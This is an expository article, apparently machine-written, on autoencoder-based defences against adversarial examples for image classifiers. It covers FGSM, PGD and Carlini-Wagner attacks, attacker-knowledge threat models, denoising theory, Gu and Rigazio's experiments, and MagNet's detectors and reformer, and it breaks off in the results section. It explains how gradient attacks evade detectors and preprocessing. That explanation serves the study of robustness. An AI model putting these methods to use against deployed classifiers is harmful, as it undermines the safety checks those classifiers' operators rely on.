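# Autoencoder defences against adversarial examples: MagNet, the attacks that defeated it, and the methods that followed

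## Adversarial examples, attacks and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has slightly changed on purpose so that the model mislabels it, while a person would not. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known case, in which a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label it a gibbon. The two pictures look the same to a person.

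Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and clean the image before the classifier receives it. MagNet (2017), an early example, cleans images with autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. Whether such a defence works depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the image and how much the attacker knows about the defence.

Most of the experiments use two small labelled image datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as truck, frog and airplane, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A classifier receives an MNIST image as a list of 784 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072 (three colour values per pixel), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. MNIST is much easier, and results on it can mislead. For example,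 Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Some of the methods forced slightly larger changes to MNIST digits, but none forced visible changes to CIFAR-10 images.

### Measuring the change

Nobody has a formula that matches human eyesight, so researchers fall back on a family of distances called Lp. If δ is the list of changes to the image, then

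‖δ‖p = (Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

Four members of the family matter here. L0 (a limiting case of the formula) counts the pixels that changed. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L-infinity (L∞) is the size of the largest change. If the pixels of a four-pixel greyscale image change by +0.3, −0.4, 0 and 0, the L0 distance is 2, L1 is 0.7, L2 is 0.5 and L∞ is 0.4.

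The four measures can give very different distances for the same change to a real image. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all four, but shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a change that is hard to see, gives an L∞ distance of 0.031, an L2 distance of about 1.7 and an L1 distance of about 96. For comparison, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) sets L1 limits of 2 and 4 for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. A claim that a defence withstands "small" changes therefore means little without the measure and the limit.

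### Three attacks

All three attacks below use gradients. Training moves a network's parameters in the direction that lowers a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the image instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss.

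The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient, throws away everything except its signs, and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label and L the loss. A tiny change to each pixel can matter because the effects add up. In a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. With 3,072 inputs and ε at 8/255, the increase is about 96 times m. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. With ε at 0.25, FGSM made a simple one-layer classifier mislabel 99.9% of the MNIST test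 set.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this additive model. FGSM works whether or not that explanation is correct, but the explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the original image and its FGSM version lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function bent more often along the attack direction than along a random one.

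Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker starts from a random point within the allowed limit, takes a small step of size α along the sign of the gradient, pulls back any pixel that has strayed past the limit, and recomputes the gradient for the next step:

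xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

Π stands for the pulling back, or projection. For CIFAR-10 they set the limit at 8 on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file and the step size at 2. A pixel value of 100 can then end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

The extra steps make the attack stronger. Against one CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, FGSM left 56.1% of test images correctly classified, seven steps of PGD left 50.0%, and twenty steps left 45.8%. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

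The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and do as much damage as they can within it; here the attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for the smallest change that produces it. In the L2 version, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where

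f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′) is the list of logits, the raw scores that the network gives each label before it converts them into probabilities. The inner part of f is the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of t. While this difference is positive, the attack has not succeeded, and minimising f reduces it. The constant c sets how much weight success gets relative to keeping the perturbation small, and the attacker uses binary search to look for the smallest c that still yields the wrong label. Writing each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimising over w keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 without clipping.

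The confidence parameter κ (kappa) sets how far past the border the attacker goes. Suppose the highest logit among the labels other than the target is 12. With κ at 0, f stops falling once the target's logit reaches 12, so the network only just classifies the result as the target. With κ at 20, f keeps falling until the target's logit reaches 32, assuming the other logit stays at 12. The network is then far more confident in the wrong answer, but this usually requires a larger change to the image.

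With κ at 0 and wrong labels chosen at random, the attack succeeded on every image that Carlini and Wagner tried, at an average L2 distance of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the two closest images of different classes in a sample of 10,000 from CIFAR-10 are 3.61 apart, according to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). The attack also succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation had made the gradients so small that computers rounded them to zero, which stalled the earlier attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples.

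### Transferability

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, even one with a different design and different training data. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker who cannot inspect a model train a substitute, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer between models to the breadth of the regions where adversarial examples lie. A perturbation only has to point in roughly the right direction, and models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so many of the same directions fool them. Examples that are misclassified with higher confidence also transfer more often. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and raised the confidence parameter κ step by step. The share of examples that transferred from one network to the other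 rose steadily and came close to 100% at a κ of about 20. Transfer also improves when each example is built to fool several local models at once, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) describe in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*.

Transfer is still usually weaker than a direct attack. The CIFAR-10 network that had 45.8% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD had 64.2% accuracy on seven-step examples made with a separately trained copy, and 86.0% on those made with a copy that had ordinary training.

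### What the attacker knows

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) assume that the attacker always knows the classifier completely, but they vary how much the attacker knows about the defence in front of it.

An oblivious attacker does not know that the defence exists, or ignores it, and builds adversarial examples on the bare classifier. This is the easiest test to pass, and a defence that fails it will fail the harder ones. A gray-box attacker knows the defence's design and training data but not its trained parameters. This attacker can train a copy of the defence, attack the copy and rely on the resulting adversarial examples to transfer to the original. A white-box attacker also knows the parameters, and everything else except the outcome of any random draws the defence makes while running. This attacker can treat the defence and classifier as one larger network and attack that. In their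 paper on detection, Carlini and Wagner call nearly the same three levels zero-, limited- and perfect-knowledge, though their limited-knowledge attacker also lacks the exact training data.

Papers use the term "black-box" for different kinds of attack, so a defence with good "black-box" results may have faced any of them. Meng and Chen apply it to an attacker who lacks the defence's parameters, and their "blackbox" experiments use oblivious attacks. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) likewise reserves it for an attacker unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner, in their work on detection, use it for the limited-knowledge attack, which is close to gray-box. Mądry and colleagues use it for examples transferred from another network. In the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019),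 a blackbox attacker can see only the model's outputs. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) avoids this ambiguity by grading knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the detector on two separate scales.

### Accuracy, and the limit of 8/255

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within a stated limit. Both figures are necessary because a defence can raise one while lowering the other. The attack-resistant CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have clean accuracies of 82–94% and robust accuracies of 27–64%.

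Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for networks of any useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that this gives only an upper bound, since a stronger attack might cause more errors. A high measured robust accuracy can therefore result from either a good defence or a poor attack.

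On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is an L∞ distance of 8/255, which means each colour value can change by at most eight brightness levels out of 255. This limit became standard largely by precedent. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested with it in 2017. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses it for its CIFAR-10 leaderboard because it was already established in the literature. *SORA* (2026) also adopts it because previous work did.

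The rationale for this habit is that the change should never alter the true label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close CIFAR-10 images of different classes come to each other. The closest pair in the training set is 0.212 apart in L∞, or about 54 brightness levels, so two images that each move by 8 levels cannot meet. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a change of 16/255 as barely detectable in its sample pictures, and the class as hard to recognise at 30/255. A limit of 8/255 is well below both, but these findings give no reason to prefer 8 to, say, 6 or 10. MNIST tolerates a much larger limit, commonly 0.3, because its pixels are nearly all black or white. A limit above 0.5 would no longer preserve the label, because an attacker could turn every digit into the same flat grey.

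Even a limit of 8/255 may be too large to preserve every image's label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the images that had fooled their best model. They estimate that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, and that people would score about 90% on the attacked test set. The study was small. Its estimate is compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because a picture can stop looking like a horse without coming near any real photograph of something else. If the estimate holds, a robust accuracy of 100% at this limit is not a sensible target.

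### Autoencoders and the manifold assumption

An autoencoder has two halves. An encoder turns the input into an internal code, typically a simpler description of the image, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts both halves to make the output match the input, commonly by minimising the mean squared error over the training images:

loss = average of ‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖²

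The reconstruction error is the difference between an image and the autoencoder's rebuilt version of it. It should be small for images like those in the training set, and defenders hope it will be larger for any others.

That hope draws on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data lie on or near a thin, curved surface (a manifold) with many fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, almost all possible 784-pixel images look like static, and handwritten sevens vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, such as slant and thickness. On this view, adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has pushed off the surface into regions where the classifier had no training data.

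MagNet relies on this hypothesis. Its detectors use reconstruction error as a stand-in for distance from the manifold, and its reformer, the network that reconstructs the image, is meant to move an input that lies off the manifold to a nearby natural one. Yet Meng and Chen present the hypothesis as something that researchers "speculate". They also build part of it into their definition of an adversarial example, which must be an input that does not occur naturally.

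Even if the hypothesis holds, the defence works only if the autoencoder has learned the manifold accurately and returns a stray input to a natural image with the right label. Training guarantees neither, because the basic loss covers only normal images and doesn't directly constrain the output for an altered one. An early warning came in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues tested a classifier built on a generative model of MNIST, which had learned to represent the digits as well as to tell them apart. FGSM with ε at 0.25 fooled it on 97.5% of the test images.

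## 2014: denoising autoencoders in front of a classifier

Unlike a basic autoencoder, a denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct each clean training image from a copy corrupted with random noise.

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, developed the method to learn better features for classifiers, with no attacker in mind. They set a randomly chosen share of each image's pixels to 0 and trained the network to restore the missing values. In their account, corrupted images mostly lie off the data manifold, and the network learns to "project them back", taking bigger steps from points farther away. If adversarial examples also lie off the manifold, the same network might project them back too.

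### What the best denoiser does

The theory is simplest for Gaussian noise, where each pixel value receives an independent random amount η with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Writing r for the whole autoencoder, encoder and decoder together, the training loss is

loss = average of ‖x − r(x + η)‖²

Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy image, but the network outputs only one. Milanfar and Delbracio (2024), in *Denoising*, show that the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of those clean images, weighted by their probability given the noisy one. When the noise is strong, many different images contribute to the average, so it looks blurry.

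Tweedie's formula expresses the same average in another way. If x̃ is the noisy image, the best denoiser returns

r*(x̃) = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

Here p_σ is the probability density of the noised data, which is the density of the clean data blurred by the noise. The score, which is the gradient of log p_σ, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. The best denoiser therefore moves its input towards where data are denser.

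Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) sketch the short proof in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. The density p_σ(x̃) is an average of bell curves, one centred on each possible clean image x. Differentiating a bell curve with respect to x̃ multiplies it by (x − x̃)/σ². The score at x̃ is therefore the average of (x − x̃)/σ² over the clean images that could have produced x̃, weighted by their probability. Multiplying by σ² and adding x̃ gives the average of x, which is the best denoiser's output. *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024) traces the result to a 1956 paper by Robbins, who credited Maurice Tweedie, and to an independent publication by Miyasawa in 1961.

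Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved a version for denoising autoencoders with very little noise. As σ shrinks towards 0,

r*(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x) + terms much smaller than σ²

where p is now the density of the clean data. Training therefore teaches the network which way the density rises, even though nobody ever gives it the density. This version requires p(x) to be above 0. If the data lie exactly on a thin surface, that condition fails everywhere off the surface, which is where a defender needs the formula most. Tweedie's version avoids the problem because Gaussian noise spreads some probability over the whole space.

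Alain and Bengio also showed that, for small σ, the denoising loss is nearly the same as

average of ‖x − r(x)‖² + σ² · ‖∂r/∂x‖²

The second term is the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the input, so it penalises output that changes with the input. The first term penalises inaccurate copies of the training images, so the output must still vary from one natural image to the next. The best compromise is a network whose output changes when the input moves along the manifold but changes little when the input moves at right angles to it.

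### A Gaussian example

The effect is easy to calculate when the clean data themselves follow a Gaussian distribution. Take data with mean 0 and variance λ in some direction. Adding noise raises the variance in that direction to λ + σ², and the score at a point a distance x̃ from the mean is −x̃/(λ + σ²). Putting this into Tweedie's formula gives

r*(x̃) = x̃ · λ/(λ + σ²)

so the denoiser shrinks each direction by its own factor. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes σ² as a threshold: the denoiser keeps directions in which the data vary much more than the noise and removes those in which they vary much less.

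Suppose that σ is 0.1, so σ² is 0.01, and that the data have variance 1 in a direction along the manifold and 0.0001 in a direction off it. The factor is then 1/1.01 = 0.990 along the manifold and 0.0001/0.0101 = 0.0099 off it. A change of 0.5 off the manifold shrinks to about 0.005. A change of 0.5 along the manifold only shrinks to 0.495, so the denoiser does little to stop an attacker who can fool the classifier by moving in that direction. Training with more noise would shrink that change further, but with σ at 1 the denoiser would halve every difference in that direction, including the differences that the classifier needs.

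Real data manifolds are curved, but a similar result holds near them. *Landing with the Score* (2025) proves that as σ goes to 0, the output of the ideal denoiser approaches the nearest point on the manifold, provided the input is close enough to the manifold. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) bounds the remaining error by a constant times σ|log σ|. Neither result guarantees that the nearest point has the right label.

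The ideal denoiser can also fail between clusters of data. *Representation Learning* (2012) points out that the score is zero at the peaks of the density but can also be zero at its low points. Suppose all clean data sit at −1 or +1, in equal numbers, and σ is 0.5. An input at 0 is equally likely to have come from either side, so the best denoiser leaves it at 0, where there are no data. It moves inputs at −0.1 and 0.1 to about −0.38 and 0.38, making the gap between them nearly four times as wide. A denoiser can therefore magnify a small change when the input is ambiguous.

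### Gu and Rigazio's experiments

In December 2014, Gu and Rigazio, two researchers at Panasonic, tested autoencoders as a defence in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They assumed that some change to an image will always fool a classifier, and aimed to make the smallest such change larger and so easier to notice.

They trained four classifiers on MNIST: two fully connected networks with two hidden layers each (100 or 200 units per layer), a classifier built on an autoencoder's features, and a convolutional network. The classifiers mislabelled between 0.9% and 2.0% of the clean test digits.

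The attack came from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name. Like the later Carlini-Wagner attack, it looks for a small change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. It does this by minimising the size of the change plus the classifier's loss on that label. Szegedy and colleagues tuned the balance between these two terms for each image. To save time, Gu and Rigazio used one balance for each classifier, chosen so that the classifier misclassified at least 99% of the altered digits.

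Both papers report the size of the changes as an average distortion, which is the root-mean-square change per pixel:

distortion = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / 784 )

Multiplying the distortion by 28, the square root of 784, gives the L2 distance. Gu and Rigazio's printed formula for distortion omits the square root, but their values only make sense with it. The attack fooled the undefended classifiers with average distortions of 0.084 to 0.098, or L2 distances of about 2.4 to 2.7. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the attack on a network with two layers of 200 units and measured 0.089, close to Gu and Rigazio's 0.087.

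They first tried simple ways of cleaning the images. The stronger of two blurs cut the convolutional network's error on adversarial digits from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. Adding random noise helped less, though later defences developed that idea much further.

An autoencoder did far better. It had layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units, so it compressed each digit to 128 numbers and rebuilt it from them. They trained it to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and to return clean digits unchanged. They used the attacker's noise in training, instead of the random noise used for an ordinary denoising autoencoder.

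An autoencoder trained on attacks against a classifier cut that classifier's error on new adversarial digits from nearly 100% to between 2.2% and 2.7%. Error on clean digits rose by at most about a third of a percentage point. The autoencoders also worked on attacks against other classifiers. The highest error was 9.2%, when an autoencoder trained on attacks against the convolutional network cleaned attacks on the autoencoder-based classifier. Gu and Rigazio concluded that adversarial noise has a simple structure that an autoencoder can easily learn to remove.

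They then trained a plain denoising autoencoder, which had seen only clean digits and Gaussian noise. These are the error rates on adversarial digits that Gu and Rigazio report for each defence:

| Classifier | Autoencoder trained on attacks against this classifier | Denoising autoencoder, σ = 0.1 | Denoising autoencoder, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 2.3% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
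| Two layers of 200 units | 2.2% | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Autoencoder features | 2.7% | 11.5% | 16.3% |
| Convolutional | 2.6% | 9.1% | 15.3% |

The version trained with σ at 0.1 removed roughly 90% or more of the errors without having seen an adversarial example. Gu and Rigazio call it almost as good as the autoencoder trained on attacks, which is generous, since it left two to four times as many errors. Its training noise was about the same size as the attacker's changes, which ranged from 0.084 to 0.098. Noise of 0.5 is several times larger, and a denoiser trained on it probably also smooths away parts of the digit.

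### Attacking the autoencoder and classifier together

All of these adversarial digits came from oblivious attacks, which targeted the classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio then ran a white-box attack on the autoencoder and classifier together, looking for changes that the autoencoder would not remove.

The attack succeeded with smaller changes than the bare classifiers had required. Average distortion fell by 41–60%, to between 0.038 and 0.051, or about 1.1 to 1.4 in L2 distance. The autoencoder had removed the old adversarial examples but made the system as a whole easier to attack. Gu and Rigazio report the same weakness for the plain denoising autoencoder but give no distortion figures.

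The defence failed, but how much worse it made matters is less certain, because a better attack might find smaller changes. Szegedy and colleagues searched more carefully and needed a distortion of only 0.065 against a somewhat different network with two layers of 200 units. Carlini and Wagner's later average L2 distance of 1.76 on MNIST is equivalent to a distortion of 0.063. Gu and Rigazio's figures for the bare classifiers may therefore be too high, which would exaggerate the gap. But both lower figures are still above 0.051, and a better attack would presumably lower the figures for the defended networks too.

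Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has extra "blind-spots" because its training ignores the classification task. Its loss penalises reconstruction errors of the same size equally, whether they leave the label unchanged or turn a 4 into a 9, so an attacker can look for small input changes that cause the second kind. They tentatively attribute the plain denoising autoencoder's blind-spots to imperfect training, but test neither explanation. Imperfect training is probably not the only cause, since even an ideal denoiser can magnify small changes to inputs that lie between clusters. They also recognised that other kinds of preprocessing have the same problem, because an attacker can send gradients through them too.

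### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio concluded that the defence had to be part of the classifier's own training. Their proposal, the Deep Contractive Network, borrows from the contractive autoencoder, which adds a penalty on the derivatives of the internal code with respect to the input. Applied to a classifier, the ideal penalty would fall on the derivatives of the final output with respect to the image, but this was too expensive to compute during training. They penalised each layer separately instead:

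loss = L(output, label) + Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, h₀ is the image, and λⱼ sets the strength of the penalty on that layer. The derivative of the whole network is the product of the derivatives of its layers, so keeping each one small limits how much a change to the image can grow as it passes through the network. The penalty also dampens responses that the network may need to tell digits apart, and Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that it limits the network's capacity.

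The gains were modest, as the average distortions in Gu and Rigazio show:

| Classifier | Bare | With autoencoder in front | Deep Contractive Network | Clean error, bare → contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 | 1.8% → 2.3% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 | 1.6% → 2.0% |
| Autoencoder features | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 | 2.0% → 2.0% |
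| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 | 0.9% → 1.2% |

The attacker had to make changes 8–27% larger than against the bare classifiers, but the attack still succeeded every time. Simpler methods achieved much of this gain. For the network with two layers of 200 units, adding Gaussian noise to the input during training raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.095, and adding it to the hidden layers too raised it to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the contractive penalty. Alain and Bengio's result would suggest this, since training with a little noise acts much like a penalty on derivatives. Combining the penalty with input noise gave a distortion of 0.108 and a clean error of 2.2%.

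Goodfellow and colleagues, writing in the same month, credited Gu and Rigazio with some of the first steps towards resistant models, but noted that no model yet resisted attack while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean images. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) found the layer-wise penalty hard to compute efficiently for wide layers and liable to lower test accuracy. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) noted that the evidence for the network's robustness came from tests with the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, and that many stronger attacks had appeared since. Penalties on derivatives are still used for other purposes. *DREG* (2026), for example, proposes a layer-wise version as a general aid to training, with the penalty strongest where a layer is most sensitive.

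## 2017: MagNet's detectors, reformer and published results

Gu and Rigazio had concluded that the defence should be built into the classifier's training. Three years later, Meng and Chen went back to placing separate autoencoders in front of an unchanged classifier, and added the option of rejecting an image. They wanted a defence that an operator could attach to any existing classifier and that could be trained on normal images alone, because earlier detectors trained on adversarial examples from one attack had generalised poorly to other attacks.

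Meng and Chen trace misclassification to two situations. In the first, the image lies far from the data manifold, as a picture with no digit in it would, but the classifier must still choose a digit. In the second, the image lies just off the manifold, where the classifier generalises poorly. MagNet's detectors reject images that seem far from the manifold, and its reformer moves the rest towards it. The name comes from a comparison with a magnet, which pulls in nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones.

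### One image through MagNet

The CIFAR-10 version has a reformer and three detectors. One detector uses reconstruction error, and two use the classifier's output. An image x passes through in four steps:

1. An autoencoder rebuilds the image as ae(x).
2. The reconstruction-error detector measures the distance between x and ae(x) and rejects x if the distance is above a threshold.
3. The classifier processes both x and ae(x). The two remaining detectors reject x if the resulting probabilities differ too much.
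4. If no detector has rejected x, the reformer rebuilds it, and the classifier labels the rebuilt image.

MagNet rejects an image if any detector rejects it. The MNIST version skips step 3 and uses two reconstruction-error detectors, which Meng and Chen found sufficient for digits. In both versions, the classifier labels the rebuilt image, even when x is normal, so the reformer must preserve the information the classifier uses.

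### Reconstruction error and its threshold

The reconstruction-error detector calculates

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

with p equal to 1 or 2. The choice of p affects which errors stand out. Suppose the autoencoder gets all 784 pixels of a digit wrong by 0.01. The L1 error is 7.84 and the L2 error is 0.28. If it instead gets a single pixel wrong by 0.5, both errors are 0.5. The L1 detector therefore reacts more strongly to the faint, widespread error, and the L2 detector to the concentrated one. Meng and Chen used one of each on MNIST and only L1 on CIFAR-10.

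They set the threshold without using any adversarial examples. They first chose a false-positive rate, which is the share of normal images that they were willing to reject by mistake. They then measured the reconstruction errors of 5,000 normal images kept out of training, and chose a threshold that kept false positives within that rate. The threshold should be as low as this limit allows, since a lower one catches more attacks. (Their text says "highest", which must be a slip, because raising the threshold only reduces false positives.)

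MagNet allowed each detector a false positive rate of 0.1% on MNIST, or five of the 5,000 images, and 0.5% on CIFAR-10, or 25 images. On MNIST, the threshold can therefore be set at the sixth-largest error, so that only five images exceed it.

This procedure limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many attacks the detector will catch. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) criticise MagNet and several other detectors for lacking any guarantee about when detection must succeed.

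Reconstruction error is also an unreliable measure of distance from the manifold, because an autoencoder can rebuild some abnormal inputs very well. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves this for linear autoencoders, which rebuild each input by projecting it onto a flat surface fitted to the training data. The surface extends indefinitely, so a point on it has zero error no matter how far it is from the data.

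For example, suppose all the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear autoencoder with a one-number code rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly. It rebuilds (0.5, 0.6) as (0.55, 0.55), an error of about 0.07. The detector would accept the distant point and might reject the nearby one.

Bouman and Heskes found similar behaviour in a nonlinear autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched its internal codes and produced an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. They did not find such images in every network they trained, and the problem was milder in networks that used only sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs. MagNet's main autoencoders use sigmoids, and pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so its detectors may be less affected than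 these examples suggest.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) links the failure to the network's capacity. An autoencoder with too much capacity can also reproduce abnormal inputs and so miss them, while one with too little reconstructs some normal images badly and raises false alarms.

### Comparing the classifier's outputs

Small adversarial changes often leave the reconstruction error within the normal range. Meng and Chen noticed that the classifier's output for such an image could still differ greatly from its output for the autoencoder's reconstruction, while the two outputs should be nearly the same for a normal image. The other two CIFAR-10 detectors measure the difference between these outputs.

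Let P be the classifier's list of label probabilities for x, and Q its list for ae(x). The detectors calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where

M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the two lists are identical. With natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the lists have no label in common.

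Used directly, this measure misses many differences because classifiers turn their logits into probabilities with an exponential function called softmax. If one logit is much larger than the rest, its label gets a probability of almost exactly 1. That can happen for both x and ae(x), even when the autoencoder has removed most of the winning label's lead. Meng and Chen therefore divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

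Pᵢ = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/T)

Here lᵢ is the logit for label i. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly, so differences between the logits show up in them again.

A made-up case with two labels shows the effect. Suppose that the winning logit leads the other by 20 on x but only by 8 on ae(x). With no temperature, the winning probabilities are above 0.9999 and about 0.9997. With T at 10, they are 0.88 and 0.69. The divergences for this case, and for one with leads five times as large, are:

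| Lead on x → lead on ae(x) | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 8 | 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| 100 → 40 | almost 0 | 0.006 | 0.034 |

A temperature of 40 suits the larger leads, but it shrinks the smaller ones so much that both lists come close to an even split, so 10 suits those better. Meng and Chen used one detector at each temperature, with a false-positive rate of 1% for this type of detector. In their tests, low temperatures worked better on adversarial examples made with a low confidence parameter κ, and high temperatures on those made with a high κ, as the example suggests.

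These detectors also miss some adversarial examples. If an adversarial change survives the autoencoder, the classifier gives much the same wrong output for x and ae(x), so the divergence stays small.

### The reformer

According to Meng and Chen, an ideal reformer leaves the classification of normal images unchanged and moves adversarial images close to normal ones. They considered adding random noise, which might disrupt an attacker's changes, but noise alters both kinds of image indiscriminately. An autoencoder can base its changes on what it has learned about normal images.

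MagNet's autoencoders are very small. The main one for MNIST has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Between these layers, it averages each 2-by-2 block of values into one and later expands the result back to full size. At its narrowest point it holds three grids of 14 by 14 values, or 588 numbers, compared with 784 in the image. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder compressed far more, reducing each digit to 128 numbers. The second MNIST detector uses an autoencoder with three convolutional layers and no reduction in size.

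The CIFAR-10 autoencoder also has just three convolutional layers, with 3-by-3 filters and no pooling. The first two layers have three filters each. Meng and Chen list only one for the last layer, but it needs three to produce a colour image. With three, the network has about 250 trained parameters, while Gu and Rigazio's had roughly 467,000 weights. Every layer outputs 3,072 numbers, as many as the image contains, so the network does not compress the image.

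The network could achieve a low training error by copying its input, because nothing forces it to simplify. The reconstruction error would then be close to zero for every image, and the reformer would do almost nothing. Meng and Chen instead trained the network as a denoising autoencoder, adding Gaussian noise to its inputs with a standard deviation of 0.025, or about six brightness levels out of 255. This encourages the network to smooth out small, irregular variations.

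The autoencoder can only correct an image locally. Each layer takes its input from 3-by-3 blocks of the previous layer, so after three layers each output pixel depends on a 7-by-7 patch of the original image. The network can learn what small patches of natural photographs look like, but a patch that size is too small to show whether the picture is of a frog or a truck. The network should remove faint speckle well, but it probably lets through smooth changes that extend over a larger area. Moving an image back to the manifold of natural images is therefore only a loose description of what it does.

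Sample digits in the paper show how an MNIST reformer changes attacked images. The attacker's changes have no obvious pattern before reforming, but the differences from the original that remain afterwards follow the shape of the digit. The reformer seems to have replaced the attacker's noise with its own reconstruction errors, which the classifier tolerates.

### Results against oblivious attacks

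Meng and Chen tested MagNet against ten oblivious attacks on each dataset. These included FGSM, an iterative version of it that resembles PGD without the random start, and three forms of the C&W attack. Another was DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier with a linear one and steps towards the nearest boundary between labels. All the attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success, which makes the attacker's job easier.

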